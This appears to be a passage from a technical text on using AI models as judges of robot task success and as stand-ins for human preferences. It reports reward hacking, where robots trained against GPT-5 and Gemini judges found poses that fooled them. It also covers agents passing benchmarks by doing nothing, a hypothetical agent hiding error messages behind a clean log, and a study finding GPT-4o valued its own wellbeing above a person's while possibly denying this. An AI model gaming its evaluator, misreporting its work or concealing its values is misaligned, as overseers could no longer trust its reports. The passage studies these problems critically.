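These tests don't include the newest models, such as version 3.8 of Google's Flash line and OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so 0.77 isn't necessarily the limit of what a judge can do today. Newer models may not have solved the problem, though. In Lee and colleagues' ranking, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both had larger errors than the original GPT-5.

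### A lean towards success

When the recording is ambiguous, the judges tend to answer that the robot succeeded. To find out why, Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest judge whose reasoning they could access. In several cases the model correctly identified what was uncertain and then answered "success" anyway. It assumed success by default when judging one failed stack, ending its reasoning with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No."

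In another case, a robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. One camera view made the grapes appear to be in the gripper, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma had all three views, yet its reasoning described the grapes as being in the gripper. In a third recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but a checking step in Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

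Like Gemma, Gemini 3 Flash missed many failures. One FailBench source consists of 30 scripted household episodes, all failures, and Gemini recognised only 40% of them. In the later run it recognised 57%, which also shows how much a score on 30 episodes can change.

Lee and colleagues found similar mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robot work. A robot trying to open a drawer missed the handle and collapsed beside it, and the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model said that fingers closed around the handle and the gripper dragged the box. It had filled in what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle. It also gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt to place a toy monkey on a towel, although the last frame showed the monkey hovering above the towel.

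The model can also score a success too low. In another attempt, a robot opened the drawer, but the model gave the attempt 2 out of 5. Its description stopped with the gripper about to take hold, so the model had missed the end of the video.

More reasoning doesn't seem likely to fix these errors. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one. Hard cases probably prompt more reasoning, so this doesn't show that reasoning causes mistakes, but it is evidence against the idea that the model gets hard cases wrong because it reasons too little. Combining judges helps only slightly. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best alone, and cost about three times as much to run.

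Cropping the picture did a little better. Navasardyan and colleagues first gave a model four frames and the instruction, and asked it for a rectangle around the part of the scene that would show the outcome. They then cropped the fixed-camera recordings to that rectangle and gave them to the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong. It raised the score by nearly 11 points on one set of simulated tasks but lowered it on three of the 13 sources, and the judge still reached only 0.59 on assembly.

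These results suggest that some errors come from small details in a wide shot. A crop around the stove's light might reveal the tape, but it would not show the burner's temperature.

### What a reported success is worth

Balanced accuracy doesn't tell a designer how often to trust a reported success, because that also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of successes and rejects 69% of failures, which averages to 0.77. (The split is illustrative.) If the robot succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

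0.85p / [0.85p + 0.31(1 − p)]

| True success rate | Share of attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 23% |
| 30% | 47% | 54% |
| 60% | 63% | 80% |

Early in training, when the robot succeeds one time in ten, more than three quarters of the attempts the judge labels as successes are actually failures. A designer who used these attempts as examples for further training would mostly be training the robot on failures. Once the robot succeeds 60% of the time, most of the successes the same judge reports are real.

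The judge also understates improvement. A robot that went from 10% to 60% would appear to have gone from 36% to 63%, a gain of 27 points instead of 50.

Another judge could have the same balanced accuracy but accept 69% of successes and reject 85% of failures. Of the outcomes it reported as successes, 34% would be real at the 10% success rate and 87% at the 60% rate. Anyone choosing a judge to filter data therefore needs to know both error rates.

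A designer can also make a judge stricter. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* while training a robot on imagined attempts. A video model predicted what the cameras would show if the robot took certain actions, and a vision-language model judged the predicted video. The robot trained on its real successes and the imagined attempts that passed.

The researchers compared the judge's answers with human labels for 40 attempts. When they asked the judge for a plain yes or no, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. They then accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this greatly reduced the number of accepted failures.

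A higher threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it may also discard good attempts. Suppose it lowered the share of successes accepted from 85% to 60% and the share of failures accepted from 31% to 10%. Balanced accuracy would fall from 0.77 to 0.75. But at a true success rate of 10%, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded would rise from 23% to 40%. That is a good trade for a filter when attempts are easy to generate, and Guo and colleagues could generate 500 imagined attempts per task in each round. It would be a worse trade for a robot that rarely succeeds and learns only from accepted attempts in the real world.

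After two rounds, the robot's average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46% to 87%. A robot trained only on its successful real attempts reached 75%. The comparison shows that the imagined attempts helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The system also needed people, because the judge wasn't accurate enough at first and the researchers had to fine-tune it on real attempts already labeled as successes or failures.

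A strict judge can't correct the video model's errors, either. When the model's final training used only expert demonstrations of these tasks, it generated videos of the task succeeding for 11 of 20 clips where the real interaction had failed. Even a perfect judge of videos would have accepted those 11. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data cut the number to one in 20.

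### Training on the judge's score

Random mistakes by a judge do limited harm in reinforcement learning. If the judge accepted 85% of successes and 31% of failures no matter how the robot behaved, the average reward for a policy with success rate p would be

0.85p + 0.31(1 − p) = 0.31 + 0.54p

This rises with p, so the policy that succeeds most often would still get the highest score, but the robot would need more attempts to find it.

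The two percentages depend on what the robot does. Some failures, such as those produced by tape on the light, fool the judge far more than 31% of the time, and a robot that keeps whatever behavior scores well will find them.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots that started with random movements could learn tasks from a judge's progress scores alone, with no demonstrations and no true reward. The 40 tasks included opening drawers, pressing buttons and turning a stove knob to "off". Most were simulated, so the researchers could compare the *perceived success* (the highest progress the judge reported) with the true success the simulator recorded.

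With GPT-5 as the judge, the robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 of the 40 tasks, and with Gemini they did so on 5. These general-purpose judges failed mainly because of reward hacking, where perceived success was high but true success was low. The robots found positions where an object hidden from the camera seemed to have been lifted, or where a gripper seemed to be holding an object it was only near. This is the same failure as deceptive inflation with a human evaluator.

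Schroeder and colleagues' own judge, SOLE-R1, led to a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. SOLE-R1 is a fine-tuned vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. At each step it receives the goal, the first frame, a few recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short description of what has changed and then gives a progress score from −100 to 100.

When robots trained with SOLE-R1 failed, the perceived success was usually low too. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause:

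| Main cause of the judge's error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that the pictures contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the views available | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on cues that usually go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 attempts are spread across all the judges, so each column is based on few cases. Still, the difference in the top row is large. Uncertainty about an object's state accounts for a larger share of SOLE-R1's errors partly because SOLE-R1 makes fewer errors of other kinds. When it is uncertain about the state, it tends to give a low score. This makes it harder to fool, but a robot that has nearly grasped an object may get no credit and stop attempting the grasp.

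The training data explains some of the resistance to hacking. Schroeder and colleagues added random movements to expert demonstrations in a simulator, which produced failures and recoveries. They computed progress from the true distances between gripper, object and goal. For real videos, where those distances weren't available, they measured progress by elapsed time and played some segments backwards to show progress being undone. When they left out the simulated failures, reward hacking increased substantially. The judge therefore learned not to be misled by images partly from examples whose hidden state was known.

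The researchers built SOLE-R1, the judge that performed best in their own comparison, and it still stayed below 50% on 16 tasks. Their real-robot results come from a single run per task. They warn that robots can exploit SOLE-R1 too, and that it does not replace separate safety measures.

In the same experiments, RoboReward and similar models produced almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. Lee and colleagues got much better results from RoboReward-8B on a real robot, with 20 trials for each figure:

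| Source of reward | Toy moved to towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues started with a robot that already succeeded occasionally and scored each attempt once, at the end. A robot that starts with random movements may never finish an attempt worth a high score, so it has little to learn from. Starting from a competent policy probably also makes the robot less likely to end up in strange positions that fool the judge.

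Lee and colleagues also found that judges with smaller errors on held-out recordings produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83 in simulation. But testing a judge on recordings is not enough. GPT-5 came third of 22 on their real-robot benchmark, yet robots learned to fool it in Schroeder and colleagues' experiments. Recordings made before training contain few of the tricks that a robot discovers while training against a particular judge. A designer should therefore have people check a sample of the attempts that the judge accepts late in training, when the judge's scores are highest, and not rely on its accuracy at the start.

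### Checking the state directly

When the agent is software, another program can read much of the hidden state from a disk, which is seldom possible with robots. For the agent that installs CUDA, a judge could read the log and decide whether the installation seems to have worked, or a test script could run a small calculation on the graphics chip. If the installation failed and the agent discarded the error messages, the log would look clean but the calculation would fail.

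The same choice arises for agents that use websites. A judge that reads the transcript depends heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. Screenshots are better evidence, and a query to the shop's database is better still, because it shows whether the order went to the right address when the page reads only "order confirmed".

Benchmarks use both methods. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has an agent deal with a simulated customer and then compares the final database with the one that a correct conversation should have produced, so the agent can't pass by sounding helpful. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. For some requests, such as a refund that the rules forbid, the correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing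 passes.

Written checks can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 recorded attempts by web agents with those of 12 language-model judges and of the benchmarks' own written checks. No judge was best on every benchmark. The written checks tended to undercount successes, because an agent can complete a task in a way the checks' writer didn't expect.

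A state check is also a specification, so it can leave things out. A script that reads a sensor on the burner would miss the thawed freezer, while a language model given video of the robot at the fuse box might flag the problem. It makes sense to use scripts for every condition that somebody can name and measure, and to give the judge both the final state and the recording so that it can look for what the scripts leave out. A script failure should override the judge's approval, because a well-made video is not evidence that the burner is cool.

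## Whose preferences a language model supplies

A script can check whether the burner is off, but it can't determine whether the family, halfway round the supermarket, would want the robot to go back and look. A language model might answer for the family. To do that well, it has to predict what people generally want, infer where this family differs, and keep any biases of its own out of the answer. A model could do one of these well and another badly. For example, it could correctly predict that most people hate waste but misjudge what a householder who throws out her leftovers wants.

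### Behaviour doesn't reveal goals by itself

The householder goes out and leaves a pot on low heat. The robot has a perfect record of what she did, including the position of the knob, but it can't tell whether she forgot the pot or is making stock.

Watching her for longer wouldn't fully solve this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference in returns multiplied by β, the factor for how consistently she chooses. If β is 1 and the returns are low for an unattended burner, changing β to −1 and reversing the sign of every return leaves every probability the same, because the two minus signs cancel. The original values describe someone who wants the burner off and usually acts accordingly, while the new ones describe someone who wants it on and usually acts against her own wishes. Observing her choices can't rule out the second description,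 even though nobody would believe it. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the two are almost equally simple.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proved a general result of this kind. He calls the extra premises that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, and "β is positive" is an example. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, he reports an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that it would be ridiculous to suppose Garry Kasparov was trying to lose and failed when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees about that game, but he has tried to lose to his young daughter, to encourage her, and failed because she missed the trick he had left open. The context makes the first reading ridiculous and the second sensible, and an AI doesn't automatically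 understand what the context means.

He proposes that language models can supply it, because people's writing is full of such assumptions. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. This second answer was easy because the prompt included the fact that Kasparov was trying to encourage her to play.

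Armstrong concludes that language models overcome the problem, with two caveats. The model's words have to refer to the right things in the world, which is again the issue of mismatched concepts, and the model has to apply those words to new situations as people would.

A reader who commented on his post tried the same prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version trained on human feedback gave the sensible answers, while the original gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. The test was informal, but it suggests that the useful assumptions came partly from the feedback, and so from people whom OpenAI chose and instructed. The reader points out that a different group with different instructions could have produced a different model.

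The proposal mostly moves the problem rather than solving it, because the assumptions now come from the people who wrote the training text and the people who rated the answers. This still helps, since their assumptions about chess prizes and stock pots are mostly sound and a designer would struggle to write them all down. But the robot can't confirm them by watching the householder. It can ask her about the pot, but her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the robot has to assume that she is telling the truth.

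### Knowing what people generally want

*Preference Proxies* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) was an early comparison of language models' answers with people's. It used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve onion soup. The researchers asked eight OpenAI models to list seven sub-tasks that a person would want a human-AI team to complete. GPT-4's list matched an expert list on five of the seven. When asked about three particular kitchen layouts, it matched on three, three and five.

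They then had 17 people write their own lists and compare them with the model's, and the participants rated the agreement 3.8 out of 5 on average. Every item on GPT-4's list also appeared on at least one participant's list, but this is a lenient test because an item could match any of 17 lists. One of GPT-4's sub-tasks was to chop the onions at a chopping board. The game as described to it has neither chopping nor a board, and the model had filled in what normally happens to onions. People made such mistakes too, and only 53% of them listed no infeasible sub-tasks. Verma and colleagues conclude that a model can be a proxy for people's preferences but not a substitute for them.

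*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides much newer evidence about household routines. Its benchmark contains 290 preferences in simulated homes, offices and shops. Some concern where things go and how to handle them, such as whether eggs belong in the fridge or the pantry. Others concern order, such as cleaning a surface before putting anything on it. The model gets an incomplete instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple", and has to name the preference that applies.

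Normally the model also gets three recordings of the person's earlier behaviour. The researchers removed these in one condition to test how much a model can guess without any evidence about the person. GPT-5.5 still named 82% of the preferences about placement and handling, but only 19% of those about order.

A model can therefore use convention to answer many questions about where food belongs, but convention is much less help with questions such as whether a particular family checks the stove before or after putting on its coats.

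### Inferring what one person wants

As expected, the recordings helped most where convention fails. GPT-5.5 received them as exact text records of the scene and the actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received frames of video.

| Model and type of preference | Without recordings | With three recordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement and handling | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5, order | 19% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement and handling | 32% | 63% |
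| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 14% | 52% |

The 92% result is the least informative about individuals, although it looks like the best in the table, because GPT-5.5 got most of those preferences right without any evidence about the person. It had missed 18% of placement preferences, and the recordings recovered a little over half of those. That recovery rate is more relevant to a family with unusual habits. The rise from 19% to 78% is stronger evidence that the model learned something from behaviour.

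Xu and colleagues also measured how many changes each plan needed to match the correct one. On placement tasks, where a correct plan has about 16 actions, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes when it planned directly from the recordings. They needed 2.4 when it first stated the preference in words, and 0.1 when the researchers told it the true preference. The hard part was finding out what the person wanted, not acting on it. (For preferences about order, the plans still needed nearly ten changes even with the true preference, so long plans were hard in themselves.)

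The researchers defined these synthetic people's preferences and generated their behaviour in a simulator. The main results include no scores for human observers, so a person who watched the same three recordings might do better or worse than 78%.

### From a change in behaviour to the features that matter

A robot can also look for moments when a person's behaviour departs from her instructions. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who shows a robot how to throw away a can. She steers the robot straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill, and the instruction "throw away the can" doesn't explain the difference.

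Their system queries GPT-4 twice. The first query describes the two scenes and the instruction, and adds that the person behaved differently in a way the instruction doesn't explain. GPT-4 generates possible preferences, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each. The second query gives GPT-4 the most probable preference and prompts it for the features of the scene that matter. The system then hides all other features from the robot's learning algorithm, so that the robot doesn't learn irrelevant patterns.

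If GPT-4's probabilities are too evenly spread, with an entropy above 1.0, the system asks the person instead. The robot would go ahead if one explanation had a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but it would ask if three explanations were equally likely.

In simulation, the researchers tested nine preferences that most people share, including picking ripe tomatoes and keeping food away from a hot stove. The robot tended to do better than one that used the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of the nine. A physical robot that had seen someone avoid a drill then avoided a laptop.

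The test of personal preferences, such as a favourite food, had 12 participants. GPT-4's probabilities were more spread out for these preferences, as they should have been. Robots that asked performed better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. Participants found it much less frustrating to state a preference in a sentence than to pick the relevant features from a list.

This is good evidence for asking, but weaker evidence that the model can tell when to ask, because the check compared a few clearly personal preferences with a few clearly general ones. The householder's wish to go back from the shops falls between the two. Many people would share it, so GPT-4 might be confident and wrong.

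Peng and colleagues also assume that the robot can see everything relevant. In their hot-stove example, the stove's colour shows that it is hot. Our family's stove looks the same whether it is hot or cold, so a description of the two scenes would contain nothing GPT-4 could use to explain the change in behaviour.

### What the person could see

Inferring a preference from behaviour also requires knowing what the person believed at the time. Suppose the householder always leaves when the stove's light is dark, and the burner is hot on about one in 37 of those departures. A model with a log of the true states might wrongly infer that she doesn't mind leaving a burner hot, when in fact she thought it was off.

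Verma and colleagues tested a case like this, in which a commander watching a rescue from above has to choose between two medical kits. One is heavy and close to her, and the other is light and close to where she'll treat the injured. She can't see the weights. The prompt mentioned them, then asked the model to imagine being the commander without any other information about the kits. GPT-4 chose the light kit, partly because of its weight. The researchers' answer was the heavy kit, which was closer to her. The distance to the treatment area could justify GPT-4's choice, but the weight could not, because the commander didn't know it.

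It was a single question to a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But the mistake is easy to make whenever the stand-in has more information than the person it represents. A designer can avoid it by giving the model only what the person saw, as with the judge that was meant to share an evaluator's beliefs. A designer can also make the opposite mistake, limiting the model to what the householder saw when the aim is to find out what she would want if she knew the facts. In that case, the model should keep her values but use the robot's information about the burner.

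### When the user is another language model

Two other methods refine a model's guesses over several rounds, but both studies relied on simulated users.

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4o act on its current guess at the user's preferences and compare the result with what the user did. GPT-4o revises the guess up to three times, splits it into separate parts, tests each part against the user's other examples, and drops any that they don't support well enough.

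The first test used ten rule-based users who collected objects in a grid. Each user liked one colour and one shape, and disliked one other colour and one other shape. An agent using the preferences GPT-4o inferred had an average return of 1.40, compared with 2.06 for an agent that knew the true preferences and −0.07 for one that assumed no preferences. The overlap between the inferred and true preferences was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Finding three of a user's four preferences and adding two wrong ones would give about the same score.

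In a second test, the users had preferences about writing, such as wanting a summary in the style of a tweet. On a scale from −2 to 2, summaries based on the inferred preferences scored 0.78. Summaries scored 1.07 when the model instead saw the user's earlier summaries, and 1.32 when it had both. A written preference is easier to check and correct, but it can lose details of format that an example preserves. This is a reason for the household robot to keep the recordings as well as the rule it derived from them.

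GPT-4o also simulated the users in the writing test, so it was partly predicting how another copy of itself would interpret "sharply critical". The researchers made the prediction harder by choosing preferences that the model doesn't satisfy by default. They acknowledge that a trial with people is still needed.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes' rule to conversation. The system keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary English. For each goal, it has a language model play a person with that goal, then uses the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words. Suppose the householder, at the shops, says "Did anyone check the kitchen?" If the model gives that sentence a probability of 0.006 when playing someone who wants to go home and look, and 0.001 when playing someone who wants to finish shopping, the odds of the first goal over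 the second are multiplied by six.

The list also contains an "unspecified" goal, for which the model plays a person with no stated aim. If this goal fits best, the others are probably all wrong, and the system proposes new ones. This partly removes the need to list every possible preference in advance.

However, the likelihoods are normative assumptions in another form. They reflect the model's representation of how an anxious person talks, so a householder who plays down her worries may look relaxed.

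Ma and colleagues tested the system on simulated shoppers and simulated users of a household robot. They compared it with a version that acted directly on the conversation without listing goals. Human ratings of the two versions didn't differ significantly in either setting, but a language model rating the same shopping baskets preferred the one that listed goals. The 13 human evaluations for shopping may have been too few to detect a small improvement. Still, anyone who had relied on the model instead of the human raters would have reported an improvement that the human ratings didn't confirm.

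### Preferences of the model's own

The householder has never mentioned most of the questions the robot will face, but a language model standing in for her will answer them anyway. The model's own leanings therefore matter more than they would if it always had enough evidence about her.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out to measure what 23 language models choose when they answer for themselves. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

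P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time.

The choices were more orderly than many people expected. Disorderly choices can form a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If each of the three choices were random, the probability of a cycle would be 25%, but for the largest models it was below 1%. The fitted utilities also described the choices better as models became more capable. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

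Mazeika and colleagues take this coherence as evidence that the models have value systems of their own. But a model that always answered as a typical person would also be coherent. Coherence does show that the answers aren't random, so they won't cancel out when a designer averages many of them.

### Lives at ten to one

The most disputed results are the exchange rates. The researchers asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve to each:

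U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many units of one thing have the same utility as one unit of another. In GPT-4o's estimated utilities, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing is worth more than that of a middle-class American.

These numbers are less precise than they look. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their constants. The exponential turns a moderate preference into a large ratio. For illustration, if a = 0.5 and Δb = 1.15, the rate is ten to one. With variances of 1, the same difference would mean that the model chose one Japanese life over one American life in 79% of the pairs. One of the rates for named individuals is 6.4 × 10²¹, which is far more years of life than all of humanity has ever lived, so it reflects the shape of the curve rather than any choice the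 model made.

The questions themselves may also affect the results. The model had to answer "A" or "B", with no option to call two lives equal. A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent after averaging over both orders. The prompt also described the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model preferred, so an answer depends on both what the model thinks the observation implies and what it prefers. These are hard to separate for the same reason as with a human evaluator.

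Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly. They see the denial as hiding the real values. But direct and indirect questions may just produce different answers, neither more real than the other. That would be no better for a designer who wants a stand-in, because the robot's behaviour would then depend on how someone phrased the question.

The models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable. If a designer polled several large models to represent a varied public, agreement among the models would be weak evidence that people agree.

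### Reading preferences from inside the model

The same researchers trained *linear probes*, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. They used the probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity while the model processed the outcome's description. The probe's accuracy was near chance for a model with 1 billion parameters, but close to that of the utilities fitted to the choices for a model with 70 billion.

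This makes it less likely that the orderly choices are an accident of the fitting method. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses, because a probe can find information the model doesn't use. It also doesn't show whose preference the information represents, since the activity could just as well encode how good most people would think the outcome is.

A probe might still help check a stand-in. If the model's answers for an anxious householder and a relaxed one both matched the probe's prediction of what the model would choose for itself, the designer would have good reason to suspect that the descriptions of the householders had no effect.

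Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with better ones. They simulated a citizens' assembly in which language models played citizens described using American census data. Training a smaller model on the assembly's choices raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 41.7% to 79.6% on test questions, so training can change these preferences a great deal. But no real citizens took part, and if the models that played them shared a bias, the training would have passed it on.

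### Whether the preferences are stable

Economists have their own ways of measuring preferences, often with games about dividing money. Many use a formula by Fehr and Schmidt, in which a player who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures envy of someone who has more, and β (a different β from the one above) measures guilt about someone who has less. Suppose a player decides alone how to divide 10 dollars. Each dollar she keeps beyond half adds 1 to x but widens the gap by 2, so she divides the money equally if β is above 0.5 and keeps it all if β is lower. Now suppose she is instead offered 2 of the 10 dollars and can reject the deal, which would leave both players with nothing. She accepts if 2 − 6α is positive, that is, if α is below 1/3.

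*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted this formula to models playing the second kind of game and found more guilt but less envy than in people. Such a model would negotiate poorly for the householder, offering too much and accepting offers she'd find insulting.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a newer study published by the US Federal Reserve, also found that models were generous. Most split money equally and were more averse to inequality than people usually are. However, this preference was easy to change. The models moved towards maximising their own payoff when the researchers hid the social context in the prompt or adjusted the models' internal activity. Giving the models a persona had less effect.

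They also had models search for a job, deciding at each step whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one. In this task the choices were harder to explain with any consistent preference, and the preferences were more fragile. This matters for a household robot, whose work is more like the job search than a single division of money.

A model can be consistent across hundreds of similar questions and still change its answers when the setting changes. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured consistency across similar questions. A model that stands in for a person also needs to be consistent across settings, because the designer will test it on written questions and then use it in a kitchen.

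The limited effect of personas counts against the simplest kind of stand-in, a prompt that tells the model to answer as a 45-year-old mother of two who worries about fire. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for personas that came with instructions about what to prioritise. The researchers estimated the models' preferences from games and from direct questions. Both sets of estimates broadly followed the instructions, although they also departed from the target preferences. For models without a persona, the estimates differed between games and direct questions, perhaps partly because these models had not been told what to prioritise.

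The two studies are consistent if models follow a stated preference better than they infer one from a description of a person. Nobody has tested that explanation directly on these results, but it agrees with the household benchmark, where plans for placement tasks were nearly perfect once the model knew the preference. It would also limit how much a model can contribute as a stand-in for the householder, who would still have to do the difficult part of working out how much a delay matters before the designer could tell the model.

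### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the assumption behind all of this, that a robot should do what somebody prefers. They argue that preferences leave out the meaning of the values behind them. The householder may go back to the stove because she is frightened, or because she promised the landlord, and those reasons call for different behaviour when the landlord sells the building. They also argue that some values can't be compared on a single scale. She may have no common measure for missing her father's birthday lunch and a small risk of fire, but forcing her to choose between them would still produce a number.

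They also object that a theory of maximising utility doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A householder might be happy to leave the burner on, but this also affects the neighbours upstairs, who weren't asked to compare recordings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

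The best reply is that standards don't make preferences unnecessary. "Never leave a burner on in an empty flat" doesn't settle which shelf the eggs go on, and most of a household robot's decisions are more like where to put the eggs. People also bring their preferences to the negotiation over standards, so somebody still has to find out what those preferences are. A standard about burners is also a specification over hidden states, so the robot could still learn to tape over the light.

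The objection is stronger where the preference affects other people or where a person has no settled preference to discover. In those cases it makes sense to let a standard override the learned reward and have the robot ask instead of calculating a trade-off. A language model could draft such a standard, but it can't agree to it on the neighbours' behalf. The simulated citizens' assembly had this defect, since nobody who would have to live with its consensus took part.
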